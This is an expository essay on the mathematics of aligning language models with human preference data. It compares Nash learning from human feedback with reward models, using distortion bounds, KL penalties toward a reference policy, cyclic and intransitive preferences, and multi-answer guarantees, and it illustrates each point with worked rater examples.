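A person's utility for an answer is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much they value it. Suppose that each of the 100 raters gives their first choice 1 and their last choice 0, and that some give their middle choice 0.9 while the rest give it 0.1. If the 45 raters who rank A second are the ones who give their middle choice 0.9, A has the highest average utility, at 0.705. If only the 30 who rank the answers A, B, C do so, B is highest, at 0.67. If only the 25 who rank them B, C, A do so, C is highest, at 0.525. The rankings, and therefore the preference matrix, are the same in all three cases.

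The table shows the average utility that each method achieves, as a percentage of what the best answer would achieve.

| Method | A is best | B is best | C is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery from shares | 79 | 58 | 78 |
| Lottery from cubes | 94 | 52 | 70 |
| Lottery from who won | 69 | 67 | 83 |
| Reward model, always B | 61 | 100 | 82 |

Each method except the lottery from shares comes first in one column, and the designer cannot tell from the data which column applies.

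Halpern and colleagues explain that the problem remains even if the noise in people's choices depends on how strongly they feel. Unless the chance of choosing an answer rises linearly with the difference in utility, two populations can choose each answer in the same proportions but have different average utilities, even with only two answers.

### The best possible worst case

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility this can lose. They define a method's distortion as the highest average utility any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst possible population. A distortion of 1 would be perfect, and a distortion of 2 means the method can lose half the achievable utility.

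They assume that a person chooses y over z with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(z))), where u is that person's utility and β measures how sharply choices follow utilities. At β = 0 everyone would choose at random, and as β grows people almost always choose the answer they value more. If each person makes one comparison and the number of people is unlimited, NLHF has a distortion of exactly

(β / 2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

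or about half of β when β is large. No method can guarantee less for every number of answers. Without a reference policy, a reward model's distortion is always higher than this. It approaches at least β as β grows, and it never exceeds the square of the NLHF figure. The NLHF bound also survives a limit on how far the policy may move from its starting point, where RLHF can do far worse.

Gölz and colleagues suppose, as an example, that a person picks a worthless answer over a perfect one 1 per cent of the time. That makes β about 4.6 and the distortion about 2.34, so NLHF guarantees at least 43 per cent of the achievable average. These figures are for the worst case, and the gap between the methods may be smaller on ordinary data. Halpern and colleagues cite a 2026 follow-up whose title calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner".

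The proof for NLHF uses the fact that the lottery wins at least half the time against every rival, including the policy with the highest average utility. Over the relevant range, the curve σ lies between straight lines, so a statement about win rates can be converted into one about average utilities. If the lottery's average utility were too low, it would lose to the best policy more than half the time. The distortion is the ratio between the curve's slope at zero and its average slope from 0 to β. A reward model does not compare its choice directly with the best policy, so its proof has to compare both with the average opponent and applies this ratio twice.

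Another population shows why no method can do better. Suppose β = 4.6 and 19 per cent of people value answer x at 1 and every other answer at 0. The remaining 81 per cent value x at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The small group almost always chooses x, while the large group chooses against it only 61 per cent of the time. Overall, every pair of answers splits 50–50, even though x has an average utility of 0.19 and the others only 0.08. With one comparison per person, the data therefore cannot distinguish x from the other answers.

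### What the guarantee assumes

This is the strongest argument for using plain shares as the payoff. The proof requires a lottery that wins at least half its comparisons when the rater is chosen at random, and the plain-share game provides one. The cube lottery loses to C among the 100 raters, so the proof does not cover it. A designer who accepts the assumptions therefore has a reason to choose plain shares, and that reason does not depend on which answer benefits.

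The assumptions include a value judgement, however, because average utility lets a large gain for some people outweigh smaller losses for others. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but a designer who multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them prefers the first answer. Gölz and colleagues call a high average a minimal requirement and leave fairness to later work.

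The common scale is just as important. In the population above, x is best only because the large group's favourite answers are worth 0.1 to them. If each person's favourite counted as 1, x would average 0.19 and every other answer 0.81. The lower figure rests on the assumption that people who choose almost at random, as the large group does, don't care much. But a rater may be indecisive because she is tired or finds the question hard, and decisive because she is careful. Using one β for everybody treats those differences as differences in how much people care.

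The guarantee also depends on noise in people's choices. If β grows without limit, people always choose the answer they prefer, so their choices reveal nothing about how strongly they prefer it, and the bound becomes infinite. The 100 raters choose this way, so the theorem gives no finite bound in their case.

Finally, an average over everyone can hide a group that does badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, note that the NLHF guarantee does not extend to subgroups. They used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as utilities, simulated one comparison per person in the training data, and measured distortion in six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age and expertise. For the group that fared worst, distortion averaged 1.28 under NLHF, 1.12 under an equal mixture of the four coffees, and 1.08 under a method that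 could serve different lotteries to different groups. In a second test, a language model playing different people rated six written answers. There the equal mixture did worst, at 1.74, against 1.36 for NLHF and 1.07 for the group-based method. In both tests the simulated raters always chose the option they had rated higher. The theory gives no guarantee for such raters, but the methods still did reasonably well.

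### More than one comparison per person

Asking each person for a second comparison can reveal some of the information missing from a head count. Suppose each person in the population with the small group that loves x compares x with two different answers, and their errors are independent. The same people tend to choose x both times, so x wins both comparisons 31 per cent of the time. An ordinary answer compared with two other ordinary answers wins both only 25 per cent of the time, and the designer can see from this difference that x is divisive.

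She still cannot tell whether a few people love x or a few people hate it. If 19 per cent of people valued x at 0 and everything else at 1, while the rest valued x at 0.1 and everything else at 0, x would also win both comparisons 31 per cent of the time. She could tell with a third comparison, because x would win all three 23 per cent of the time if a few people loved it and 19 per cent of the time if a few people hated it.

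Under stronger assumptions, two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the whole distribution of types of people. Halpern and colleagues describe research showing this, under mild conditions, for models in which utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features. A designer can then maximise any measure of welfare, including ones that favour the worst-off. Asking people to pick the best of three answers can reveal similar information, and how long a person takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

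Extra comparisons from each person do not help the standard methods, though. If one answer loses to every other, RLHF and NLHF both give it no more than an equal share of the probability. Gölz and colleagues prove that their lower bound applies to any method with this property, however many comparisons each person makes. The useful information is which judgements came from the same person, and the preference matrix discards it before the game begins.

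## The reference policy and the strength of its pull

The game described so far does not limit how far a policy can move from its starting point. In practice, developers usually penalise a policy for moving away from a reference policy, which is normally the starting model. They therefore have to choose the reference and how strongly to pull the new model towards it.

### A charge for distance

Munos and colleagues write the game with the penalty, known as the regularised game, as

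P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π′, μ).

Here μ is the reference policy, τ is the strength of the penalty, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(π, μ) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / μ(y)).

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as π favours answers that μ seldom gives. If the reference gives an answer 10 per cent of the time, a policy that always gives it has a divergence of log 10, or about 2.3. At strength 0.1, this lowers the policy's score by as much as losing 23 percentage points of win rate would, and at 0.01 by as much as losing 2.3 points. Each player's penalty is added to the other's score, so the scores still add up to 1.

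Munos and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The preference model may be more accurate on answers like those the reference generates, for example because the reference produced its training data. The developer may also know that the reference is safe and want to stay close to it. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) add a technical reason in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. They prove that simple self-play converges if the penalty is strong enough, and warn that it may be unstable otherwise.

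A developer can test the first reason by comparing the judge's predictions with people's choices as the model moves away from the reference. The second reason depends on a view about what counts as safe. It also justifies only part of the penalty's effect, because the penalty preserves the starting model's long-windedness or political slant as much as its caution.

### How the reference enters the solution

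Let w(y) be the win rate of answer y against the opponent's policy. A player can't affect the opponent's penalty, so it maximises

Σ π(y) w(y) − τ KL(π, μ).

Adding a little probability to y changes this total at the rate w(y) − τ log(π(y) / μ(y)) − τ. At the best reply the rate must be the same for every answer, since otherwise the player could gain by shifting probability from one answer to another. So log(π(y) / μ(y)) equals w(y) / τ plus a constant, which means that

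π(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp(w(y) / τ).

At the equilibrium, both players use the same policy, so w(y) is the win rate of y against that policy. Horwitz and colleagues identify the solution as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics in which players are more likely to choose better options but don't always choose the best one.

Take only answers A and B from the 100 raters, who prefer A by 60 to 40, and suppose that the reference gives A 10 per cent of the time. Whatever the opponent plays, A's win rate is 10 percentage points higher than B's. The formula becomes

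π(A) / π(B) = (0.1 / 0.9) · exp(0.1 / τ).

At strength 0.1 the trained model gives A about 23 per cent of the time, and at 0.01 it gives A more than 99.9 per cent of the time. A is the more likely answer only when the strength is below 0.1 / log 9, or about 0.046. The raters are the same in each case, so a training setting determines whether the majority usually gets the answer it prefers.

With two answers, the penalty works like a requirement for a supermajority. A becomes likelier than B when the share of raters who prefer it exceeds

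½ + τ log(μ(B) / μ(A)).

At strength 0.008, an answer that the reference gives 10 per cent of the time needs 51.8 per cent support, and one that it gives a millionth as often as its rival needs 61 per cent. A designer who wants to protect a cautious answer could defend such a threshold, but it depends on how often the starting model happened to write each answer.

Munos and colleagues tried four strengths in their summarisation experiment and chose 0.008. Suppose that the majority for A were only 52 to 48, with the same reference:

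| Penalty strength | Probability of A, per cent |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 23 |
| 0.01 | 45 |
| 0.008 | 58 |
| 0.005 | 86 |

All four penalty strengths were reasonable to try, and B is still the more likely answer under two of them. The strength is therefore a hidden choice, and it involves a value judgement because a stronger penalty favours the raters who already agree with the starting model. In Hugging Face's *Nash-MD Trainer*, a public tool for this kind of training, the penalty strength is an ordinary setting. If the user does not supply a reference policy, the software creates one.

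### The cycle under a penalty

When preferences form a cycle, the penalty also changes the proportions of the answers. The table shows the solution for all 100 raters under four reference policies. Each of the last three policies gives one answer 80 per cent of the time and each of the other two 10 per cent of the time.

| Reference | Strength 0.1: A, B, C | Strength 0.01: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
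| Equal thirds | 0.44, 0.34, 0.22 | 0.58, 0.17, 0.25 |
| Mostly A | 0.81, 0.06, 0.13 | 0.60, 0.10, 0.29 |
| Mostly B | 0.23, 0.74, 0.03 | 0.63, 0.18, 0.19 |
| Mostly C | 0.13, 0.32, 0.55 | 0.52, 0.22, 0.26 |

Without a penalty, the lottery is 0.57 A, 0.14 B and 0.29 C. At a penalty strength of 0.1, the option given the most weight by each of the three lopsided references still comes first. At 0.01, A comes first every time, but its probability still varies by 11 percentage points across the references. It is highest when the reference gives the most weight to B, because A beats B and so gains from being compared with it more often.

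A penalised solution can also lose to a rival on average. In the two-answer example at strength 0.1, a model that always gave A would beat the penalised solution by 58 to 42 among the raters. In *COMAL*, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) object to the penalty for this reason, since the game was meant to produce a model that wins at least half the time against every rival.

In return, the penalty makes the result steadier. Suppose there are two answers, the reference policy gives each half the time, and the penalty's strength is 0.01. A 51–49 majority for x then gives it a probability of 0.73. If the majority reverses, this falls to 0.27, whereas without the penalty it would fall from 1 to 0. Adding a near-copy of an answer also changes the result less. In the earlier example, where every majority was 50.5 to 49.5, adding a rewording of y cut x's probability from 1 to 1/3. With a penalty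 of strength 0.01, it cuts it from 0.62 to 0.49, if the reference gives x half the time and splits the other half between the two wordings of y.

### Ties and missing answers

Munos and colleagues prove that the regularised game always has exactly one equilibrium. The penalty gives each policy only one best reply. Because the game is constant-sum, any two equilibrium policies would each be a best reply to the other as well as to itself, so they must be the same policy.

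The reference policy therefore determines how the model chooses between answers that the raters leave tied. If the raters split 50–50 between two answers, the win rates are equal, so the trained model matches the reference exactly, however weak the penalty.

More generally, as the penalty shrinks towards zero, the solution approaches the von Neumann winner closest to the reference. With the penalties included, the regularised solution scores at least half against any von Neumann winner, but its raw win rate against that winner is at most half. The penalty terms must make up any difference, so the regularised solution is at least as close to the reference as every von Neumann winner.

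For example, in the earlier case where A and C tied, every lottery with at least 2/3 A and the rest C was unbeaten. If the reference gives A three times as often as C, a vanishing penalty leads to 3/4 A and 1/4 C. If it gives them equally often, the result is 2/3 A and 1/3 C. The raters are indifferent on average between these lotteries, so the starting model's probabilities determine which one is chosen.

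An answer that the reference never gives keeps zero probability at any strength, because the formula multiplies its reference probability by a finite number. *COMAL* makes the same restriction explicit by allowing only policies whose answers the starting model could produce. Language models give almost every text some tiny probability, so a strict zero is rare unless a developer blocks certain outputs. But an answer can still be so rare that no realistic majority would make it common. For example, with two answers and a strength of 0.1, even a unanimous preference multiplies an answer's odds by only 148.

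### Nash-MD and the blended opponent

Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, also mixes the reference into the opponent. In round t it forms a blend of the current model πₜ and the reference,

π̃ₜ(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ),

where η is the step size. It then favours answers that beat the blend:

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ π̃ₜ(y) · exp(η P(y ≻ π̃ₜ)).

In the idealised version, the step size η shrinks so that the weight on the reference, ητ, is 2 / (t + 2) at round t. The opponent gradually becomes the model itself, but the target is still the solution of the regularised game. After T rounds, the divergence between the target and the current model is at most 8 / (τ²(T + 1)), where τ is the strength of the penalty. A penalty ten times weaker therefore needs about 100 times as many rounds for the same guarantee.

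The version for language models keeps the weight on the reference fixed and lets the developer set it separately from the penalty. This can move the solution. With a reference of equal thirds and a penalty of 0.01, training on the 100 raters would stop changing the model at these mixtures:

| Weight of the reference in the opponent | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure self-play) | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
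| 1/8 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| 1/2 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 1 (reference only) | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.00 |

At full weight, the model learns only to beat the reference. Training then favours answers with higher Borda scores against the reference's answers, so B comes first, as it does under a reward model. A weight of 1/8, which did best in the summarisation experiment, makes little difference here. The language-model version blends the two policies one word or word fragment at a time. Munos and colleagues note that this differs from blending whole answers, and leave the difference for later work.

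### Moving the reference

Some methods keep the penalty but change the reference. *COMAL* solves the regularised game, makes the solution the new reference and repeats. In the two-answer example at strength 0.1, each round multiplies A's odds by e, or about 2.7. Over the first four rounds, A's probability rises from 10 per cent to 23, 45, 69 and 86. Ten rounds bring it above 99.9 per cent and give exactly the same result as a single round at strength 0.01.

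The original reference's influence fades over successive rounds, so the number of rounds determines how much of it remains, as the strength of the penalty did before. A developer who stops after two rounds still has a model that usually gives B. Where raters are exactly tied, the influence doesn't fade, because each round reproduces the same mixture.

Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues prove that the method converges to a von Neumann winner if each round finds the exact solution and some winner gives a positive probability to every answer the starting model can write. The second condition is demanding for a language model, which can write nonsense that a winner should exclude. However, the two-answer example converges without it. In a three-option game, theirs was the only method tested whose final policy reached the equilibrium. They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model for up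 to 42 rounds, and it won more than half its comparisons with models trained by the other methods.

*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) also starts from the reference policy and then uses each round's policy as the reference for the next, but its guarantee applies to the average of all the policies. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) instead presents an update with a fixed pull. This update converges quickly, but to the solution of the regularised game.

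A method can also use a moving policy while keeping the original reference. Tiapkin and colleagues pull the model towards both a fixed reference, which limits how far the model drifts, and an earlier version of the model, which keeps training stable. The second pull removes the need for a strong penalty, but the target is still the regularised game, so the designer still has to choose a reference and how strongly to pull the model towards it.

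### A guarantee among equally close policies

The regularised solution keeps a limited version of the original guarantee. No policy that is equally close to the reference, or closer, beats it on average. Such a policy incurs no larger a distance penalty than the solution, so if it beat the solution in raw win rate, it would also beat it in the regularised game, which is impossible at the equilibrium.

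Gölz and colleagues use this fact to extend their bound on distortion, the worst-case loss of average utility. The bound for NLHF stays the same for any reference and any penalty strength, but they compare the trained model with the best policy that is no further from the reference than that model, instead of the best policy overall. Their proof also works for other measures of distance, as long as the permitted policies form a closed convex set.

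This comparison can hide a large loss. Suppose everyone values A a little and B not at all, and noisy choices produce the 60–40 split. At strength 0.1, the model gives A 23 per cent of the time. No policy equally close to the reference gives A more often, so the model counts as perfect under the guarantee. Always giving A would provide more than four times as much average utility as the model does.

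The result is still an advantage over reward-based training, whose distortion can grow exponentially with β, the measure of how sharply people's choices follow their utilities. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which nearly all comparisons involve one popular answer that the reference almost never writes. The reward model ranks the other two answers by how they fare against the popular one, and gets their order wrong. The limit on distance from the reference prevents the policy from favoring the popular answer, so it favors the worse of the other two. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the loss can grow this fast when the comparisons come from the reference itself.

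A milder version occurs with the 100 raters. Suppose the reference gives A and B 49.5 per cent each and C 1 per cent, but the comparisons were spread evenly over all three pairs. Reward-based training makes B more likely than A at any strength, because B does so well against C. In the regularised game at strength 0.05, A gets 85 per cent, B 13 and C 2, which is closer to most raters' choice between the two common answers.

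### The same penalty on rewards

RLHF uses the same penalty. If r(y) is the reward of an answer, Halpern and colleagues give the ideal solution, which in the notation used here is

π(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp(r(y) / τ).

Here too, answers with equal rewards keep their reference proportions, and an answer with zero reference probability stays at zero. If a reward model fits the 60–40 split between A and B exactly, the difference in reward is log 1.5, or about 0.41. With a reference that gives A 10 per cent of the time, A becomes more likely than B only if the strength of the reference's pull is below 0.185. A designer who went back to rewards would therefore still have to choose the reference policy and the strength of its pull.

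The strengths are on different scales, though. Near an even split, a gap in reward is about four times the corresponding gap in win rate. The strength of 0.05 that Munos and colleagues used for RLHF therefore equals about 0.0125 in the game, so their NLHF models, at 0.008, were pulled less strongly toward the reference policy. Developers sometimes use much lower values. A recipe in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* for training models to reason sets the coefficient to 0.001, although its rewards need not be on the same scale as either of these.

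The two methods also respond differently to the size of a majority. Suppose there are two answers and the reference policy gives them equal probability. At a strength of 1, training on a well-fitted reward model reproduces both a 60–40 split and a 90–10 split. The game reproduces the first split at a strength of 0.247 and the second at 0.182, so no single strength reproduces both.

A restriction on policies can make the two targets differ even when the Bradley–Terry formula fits perfectly. Munos and colleagues give an example with three answers whose rewards are 0, log 9 and log 2. With no restriction, both methods choose the second answer. Suppose the policy must give the first answer exactly twice as often as the second, which a strong pull towards a suitable reference could roughly enforce. A mixture of two thirds of the first and one third of the second has an average reward of 0.73,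 against 0.69 for always giving the third, so reward-based training chooses the mixture. But raters prefer the third answer to that mixture by 50 to 49, so the game-theoretic method chooses the third.

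## Whether a lottery over answers respects inconsistent raters

Suppose a designer has fixed every setting, from the electorate to the reference policy, and three answers still form a cycle. The model then gives one of them at random. Whether this respects the raters depends partly on why the cycle arose, and nobody can tell that from the preference matrix.

### Three people or one

In the textbook cycle, three raters rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Majorities of two to one prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and the lottery gives each answer a probability of one third.

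*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes one person whose choices give the same figures. A doctoral student regularly offers his adviser a choice of two places to meet. Out of 30 offers of each pair, she picks the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. She always picks the place nearer to where she is teaching, and she teaches in a different building on each of Monday, Wednesday and Friday. Her ranking is consistent on any given day, and her three rankings match those of the three raters.

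These shares would also come from a third source, a rater who really prefers A to B, B to C and C to A but picks the wrong answer by accident one time in three.

Choosing each option a third of the time is a reasonable compromise for three people who want different things. It serves the adviser badly, because it would send her to the nearest place only a third of the time, when anyone who knew what day it was could do so every time. A rater of AI answers might likewise picture a beginner in one comparison and an expert in the next. Adding the missing detail to the prompt removes the cycle. The accident-prone rater has no favourite to discover, so the designer must either accept her cycle as what she wants or treat one of her preferences as a mistake.

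A person can also be inconsistent without producing a cycle in the matrix. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine a second adviser who chooses A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 90 per cent, and A over C 70 per cent. The majorities rank the places A, B, C, so the lottery always gives A. But someone who always chose from a consistent ranking, even if that ranking changed between choices, would choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time.

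### How often people contradict themselves

Research in psychology is less settled than Swamy and colleagues imply when they cite it as evidence that a reward model may misdescribe even one person. Kenneth May argued in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954) that in many economic situations no utility scale reflects people's actual preferences, even approximately. But in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Tversky counted May's work among seven earlier studies that had found no significant violation of the standard Tversky used. That standard requires that someone who chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, also chooses x over z at least half the time.

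To produce cycles, Tversky made five gambles in which the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. He expected some people to ignore a small difference in the odds and take the larger prize, but to follow the odds when the difference was large. He screened 18 students for this pattern and had each of the eight who showed it choose between every pair 20 times over five weeks. Six of the eight produced cycles, and by his test the violation of transitivity was significant for five. One student chose each gamble over the next between 75 and 85 per cent of the time, yet chose the last over the first 85 per cent of the time. The von Neumann winner for that student's choices would mix all five gambles, with about a third of the probability each on the first and fourth.

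A second experiment used pairs of college applicants described by their intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Among the 15 students who passed a similar screening, 31 per cent of the triples of applicants were intransitive, compared with the 20 per cent expected if their underlying preferences had met the standard. None of the 15 had noticed that their choices were intransitive. When Tversky showed one student his cycles, the student said he must have made a mistake somewhere. Once he heard the rule the experiment was designed to detect, he called it a reasonable way to choose.

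Regenwetter and colleagues object that the standard is wrong, because the adviser violates it without being inconsistent. They instead tested whether any mixture of consistent rankings could have produced the choices. Only one of Tversky's eight students made choices that departed significantly from any such mixture. They also examined 107 sets of choices pooled across people. Twelve fell outside the range these mixtures allow, and four of those did so significantly, about as many as chance would produce. They then repeated the gambling experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles. One student failed the test significantly, in two of the three sets.

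However, passing this test is weak evidence of consistency. The adviser and the accident-prone rater have identical shares, so both pass. The 100 raters' matrix also passes, although it could come from a population in which 85 people contradict themselves. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) therefore compared models of how people choose, using Tversky's data and four replications. Where the models made predictions, one that predicts cycles fitted best for two thirds of the participants. In *Transitive Mate Preferences*, by contrast, Wang, He and He had people choose repeatedly between potential romantic partners, and four models without cycles all explained the choices better than four models with them.

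So some people probably do have cyclic preferences, at least when an experimenter spaces the options to encourage them. In another test with 36 students, Tversky found that 13 showed the pattern with his original gambles, but only six did when he widened the gaps between the odds. AI answers can also differ slightly on one quality and clearly on another, so a rater might ignore a small difference in accuracy and choose by clarity. But these experiments involved gambles, applicants and partners, so we can't use them to estimate how often raters of AI answers do this.

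### Whether a personal cycle needs repair

The standard argument for repair is the money pump. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, she should be willing to pay a little to swap B for A, then A for C, then C for B. She then has B again and less money. But she might foresee this and refuse the first trade, so *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) requires a case in which an otherwise rational person pays for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew in advance which choices she would face.

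Tversky accepted that cycles have this drawback but doubted that they are always irrational. He argued that ignoring small differences saves effort, usually approximates what a person wants well, and is rarely exploited in practice. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) report that most theorists consider cycles irrational, and name Peter Fishburn among the exceptions. In his survey *Nontransitive Preferences in Decision Theory* (1991), Fishburn notes that some researchers blame cycles on careless choices or faulty experiments, while others think they can result from reasoned comparison.

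Fishburn, who had independently proposed the lottery for elections, also developed a theory of individual choice that permits cycles. Ordinary utility theory gives each option a number. Fishburn's gives each pair of options a number, φ(y, z), which is positive if the person prefers y to z and changes sign when the two swap places. For lotteries p and q,

φ(p, q) = Σ p(y) q(z) φ(y, z),

and the person prefers p if the total is positive. If φ(y, z) is always the difference between two utilities, u(y) − u(z), the theory reduces to the ordinary one and cycles are impossible.

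Replacing φ with the margins turns this formula into the one for the game between two lotteries. Von Neumann's theorem therefore applies, so when the number of options is finite, the person always has a lottery to which she prefers no other. *Continuous SSB representation of preferences* (Pištěk, 2018) proves that a best element exists for a wider class of such preferences. If one person's values of φ matched the 100 raters' margins, her best choice would be the same lottery as theirs.

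This is the strongest argument for giving a lottery to a single inconsistent person, but it has two weaknesses. First, φ measures how strongly she prefers one option to another, as shown by her choices between lotteries, but the matrix measures only how often she chose each option. For the accident-prone rater, a share of two thirds reflects how often she slips.

The second weakness appears after the draw. Before it, she prefers no other option to the lottery, but if the lottery produces A, she would rather have C, and the money pump can start again. The theory's users avoid this by planning ahead. *Decision Analysis under States-Additive SSB Preferences* (1987) finds the best choices by linear programming once the whole decision is written as a table. The usual method of working backwards through a sequence of decisions applies when preferences contain no cycles, so someone with cyclic preferences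 must choose a plan and stick to it. A chatbot's button for generating a new answer makes it easy to abandon the plan.

A group of consistent people can also be money-pumped. If the three raters decide by majority and share a small fee for each swap, each swap will win two votes, and after three swaps they will be back where they started, with three fees paid. Since each rater is consistent, the argument gives no reason to correct any of them. It does give a group reason not to decide by a series of separate votes, but a model with fixed probabilities doesn't use such votes.

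The designer therefore makes a hidden choice about whether to correct a rater's cyclic preferences, and could defend keeping them on Fishburn's grounds or removing them because of the money pump.

### Before and after the draw

When the cycle comes from disagreement, the lottery has to be judged as a way of treating people who want different things. Swamy and colleagues argue that it never leaves a large part of the population consistently unhappy. A 51 per cent majority is a counterexample, because the lottery then always gives the majority's answer. In a cycle of three answers the argument is better, since each answer has some chance. For the 100 raters, the chances are:

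| Raters | Ranking | First choice, per cent | Second choice, per cent | Last choice, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | A, B, C | 57 | 14 | 29 |
| 25 | B, C, A | 14 | 29 | 57 |
| 30 | C, A, B | 29 | 57 | 14 |
| 15 | B, A, C | 14 | 57 | 29 |

The lottery gives every rater some chance of getting their favourite, which no single answer can do. But the 30 raters who rank A first are four times as likely to get their favourite as the 40 who rank B first. A designer who wanted to give each rater an equal say could pick a rater at random and use that person's first choice. For the three raters with one ranking each, this method and the von Neumann winner both give each answer a one-third chance, which is one reason the lottery looks so fair in that example.

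After the draw, each user has one answer, and a majority of the 100 raters would have preferred some other answer: 55 of them if the model gives A, 60 if it gives B and 70 if it gives C. The average, weighted by the lottery's probabilities, is exactly 60, compared with 55 if the model always gave A. A designer would therefore always choose A if they cared about objections to the answer people receive, but would choose the lottery if they cared about objections to the procedure.

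Randomising also may not reduce the number of people who are dissatisfied at any one time. Swamy and colleagues object that a reward model can leave half the people unsatisfied when a population is split evenly between two options. A coin toss also leaves half of them unsatisfied on average, though not always the same half, which helps people who use a model often. If a user who shares the least favoured raters' preferences asks 20 separate questions, each with the same kind of cycle, they have about a 5 per cent chance of never getting their first choice. If someone asks a question only once, no later draw can make up for a bad one.

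### Where chance is harmless and where it is not

The draw does little harm in matters of style. If A, B and C are a formal, a funny and a plain birthday message, a user who dislikes one can ask for another with almost no effort, and some users may even welcome the variety.

Suppose instead that a parent asks about a child's fever, and that A says to see a doctor today, B to wait a day and C to give a medicine at home. If A is the right advice, the lottery gives 43 per cent of parents something else, for no reason to do with their children. Two parents with identical questions would get different advice 57 per cent of the time. When there is a correct answer, the raters' votes are evidence of it, but the lottery was not designed to estimate that answer. Mixing in the alternatives doesn't make the advice fairer to the child.

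A lottery causes a different problem for moral advice. When a man asks whether to move his father into a care home, thoughtful people may disagree about the answer without any of them being mistaken. But a verdict chosen by chance has no connection with his values or his father's wishes. If the model presents it confidently, he also cannot tell when most raters preferred a different one.

The case for a lottery is strongest when people have similar claims to something they can't share, such as the last place at a school. Advice is easier to share, because a model can describe several views in one reply. A designer can add such a reply to the comparison set as answer D. If D is a Condorcet winner, the model always gives it. But raters who like a firm answer may vote against D, and then the game could still give the user a random verdict.

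### Offering several answers

Another way to avoid a single draw is to show the user several answers and let her choose. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) say that a model offering k answers wins a comparison if the user prefers one of them to a rival model's single answer. They prove that a model can win at least k/(k + 1) of the time against every rival, and that no method can guarantee more in general. The guarantee is one half for one answer, two thirds for two, and nine tenths for nine. They call the goal universal alignment because the rate approaches 100 per cent as k grows.

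Their proof uses a game in which k + 1 players each submit one answer. The user picks her favourite, and a player scores if she picks that player's answer. In an equilibrium where all players use the same policy, each can expect to score at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. No player can do better by switching policies, so no rival can win more often than that against k answers drawn independently from the equilibrium policy. With k = 1, this is the ordinary NLHF game.

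Drawing several answers from the ordinary von Neumann winner does not give the same guarantee. Cai and Zheng prove that its win rate can stay arbitrarily close to one half, however many answers it draws. Their proof uses a narrow majority. If 51 per cent of people prefer x to y, the von Neumann winner always gives x, so extra draws only repeat it, and a rival that always gives y still wins 49 per cent of the time. If users choose at random between identical answers, the policy that is best for two draws gives x 53 per cent of the time and y 47 per cent, and it wins at least two thirds of the time.

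A cycle can also cause a shortfall, though a smaller one. For the 100 raters, two draws from the lottery win only 61 per cent of the time against a rival that always gives B, because most pairs of draws omit the favourite of 40 raters. The best policy for two draws is about 47 per cent A, 34 B and 19 C, which gives B more than twice its previous probability. But if the user sees only one answer, this policy loses by 52 to 48 to always giving A.

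The developer must therefore decide before training how many answers users will see. Cai and Zheng prove that a policy built for k answers keeps a weaker guarantee when it shows fewer, but the loss can be large. A policy built for nine answers guarantees a win rate of only 10 per cent when users see one. Training is also harder, and Cai and Zheng know of no general proof that self-play reaches an equilibrium with more than two players.

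The user also has to do more work. Reading nine replies is tolerable for a birthday message but not for a question about a fever, where a parent's preference among the replies is poor evidence of which is correct. Cai and Zheng suggest that a provider could use a small model to predict which answer a user would choose. That would spare the user the reading, but the choice of answer would then depend on another learned model.

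### Asking the raters again

A designer who finds a cycle can also go back to the people who produced it. Two simple tests distinguish the three sources of a two-to-one cycle. In the first, a rater compares all three pairs in one sitting. In the second, she judges one randomly chosen pair again on another day.

| Source of the cycle | Gives cyclic answers in one sitting | Gives the same verdict on another day |
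|---|---|---|
| Three consistent people who disagree | Never | Always |
| One person whose circumstances change | Never | 56 per cent of the time |
| One person with cyclic preferences who errs a third of the time | 33 per cent of the time | 56 per cent of the time |

The figures assume that errors are independent, but a rater who remembers her earlier answers may repeat them to seem consistent. Tversky placed unrelated choices between the repetitions to prevent this, as did Regenwetter and colleagues. Regenwetter and colleagues also recommend letting people say that they have no preference, because forcing them to choose between options they find equally good can create false cycles in small samples.

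When the first test reveals a personal cycle, the designer can show it to the rater and ask whether she wants to change her answers. Many people would. Most of Tversky's participants said that people's preferences should be transitive, and he cites a 1965 study in which people who saw their own cycles tended to revise them. But a revision does not always correct a mistake. The student who first blamed an error and then defended the rule behind his choices might have revised them if the experimenter had stopped after the first remark.

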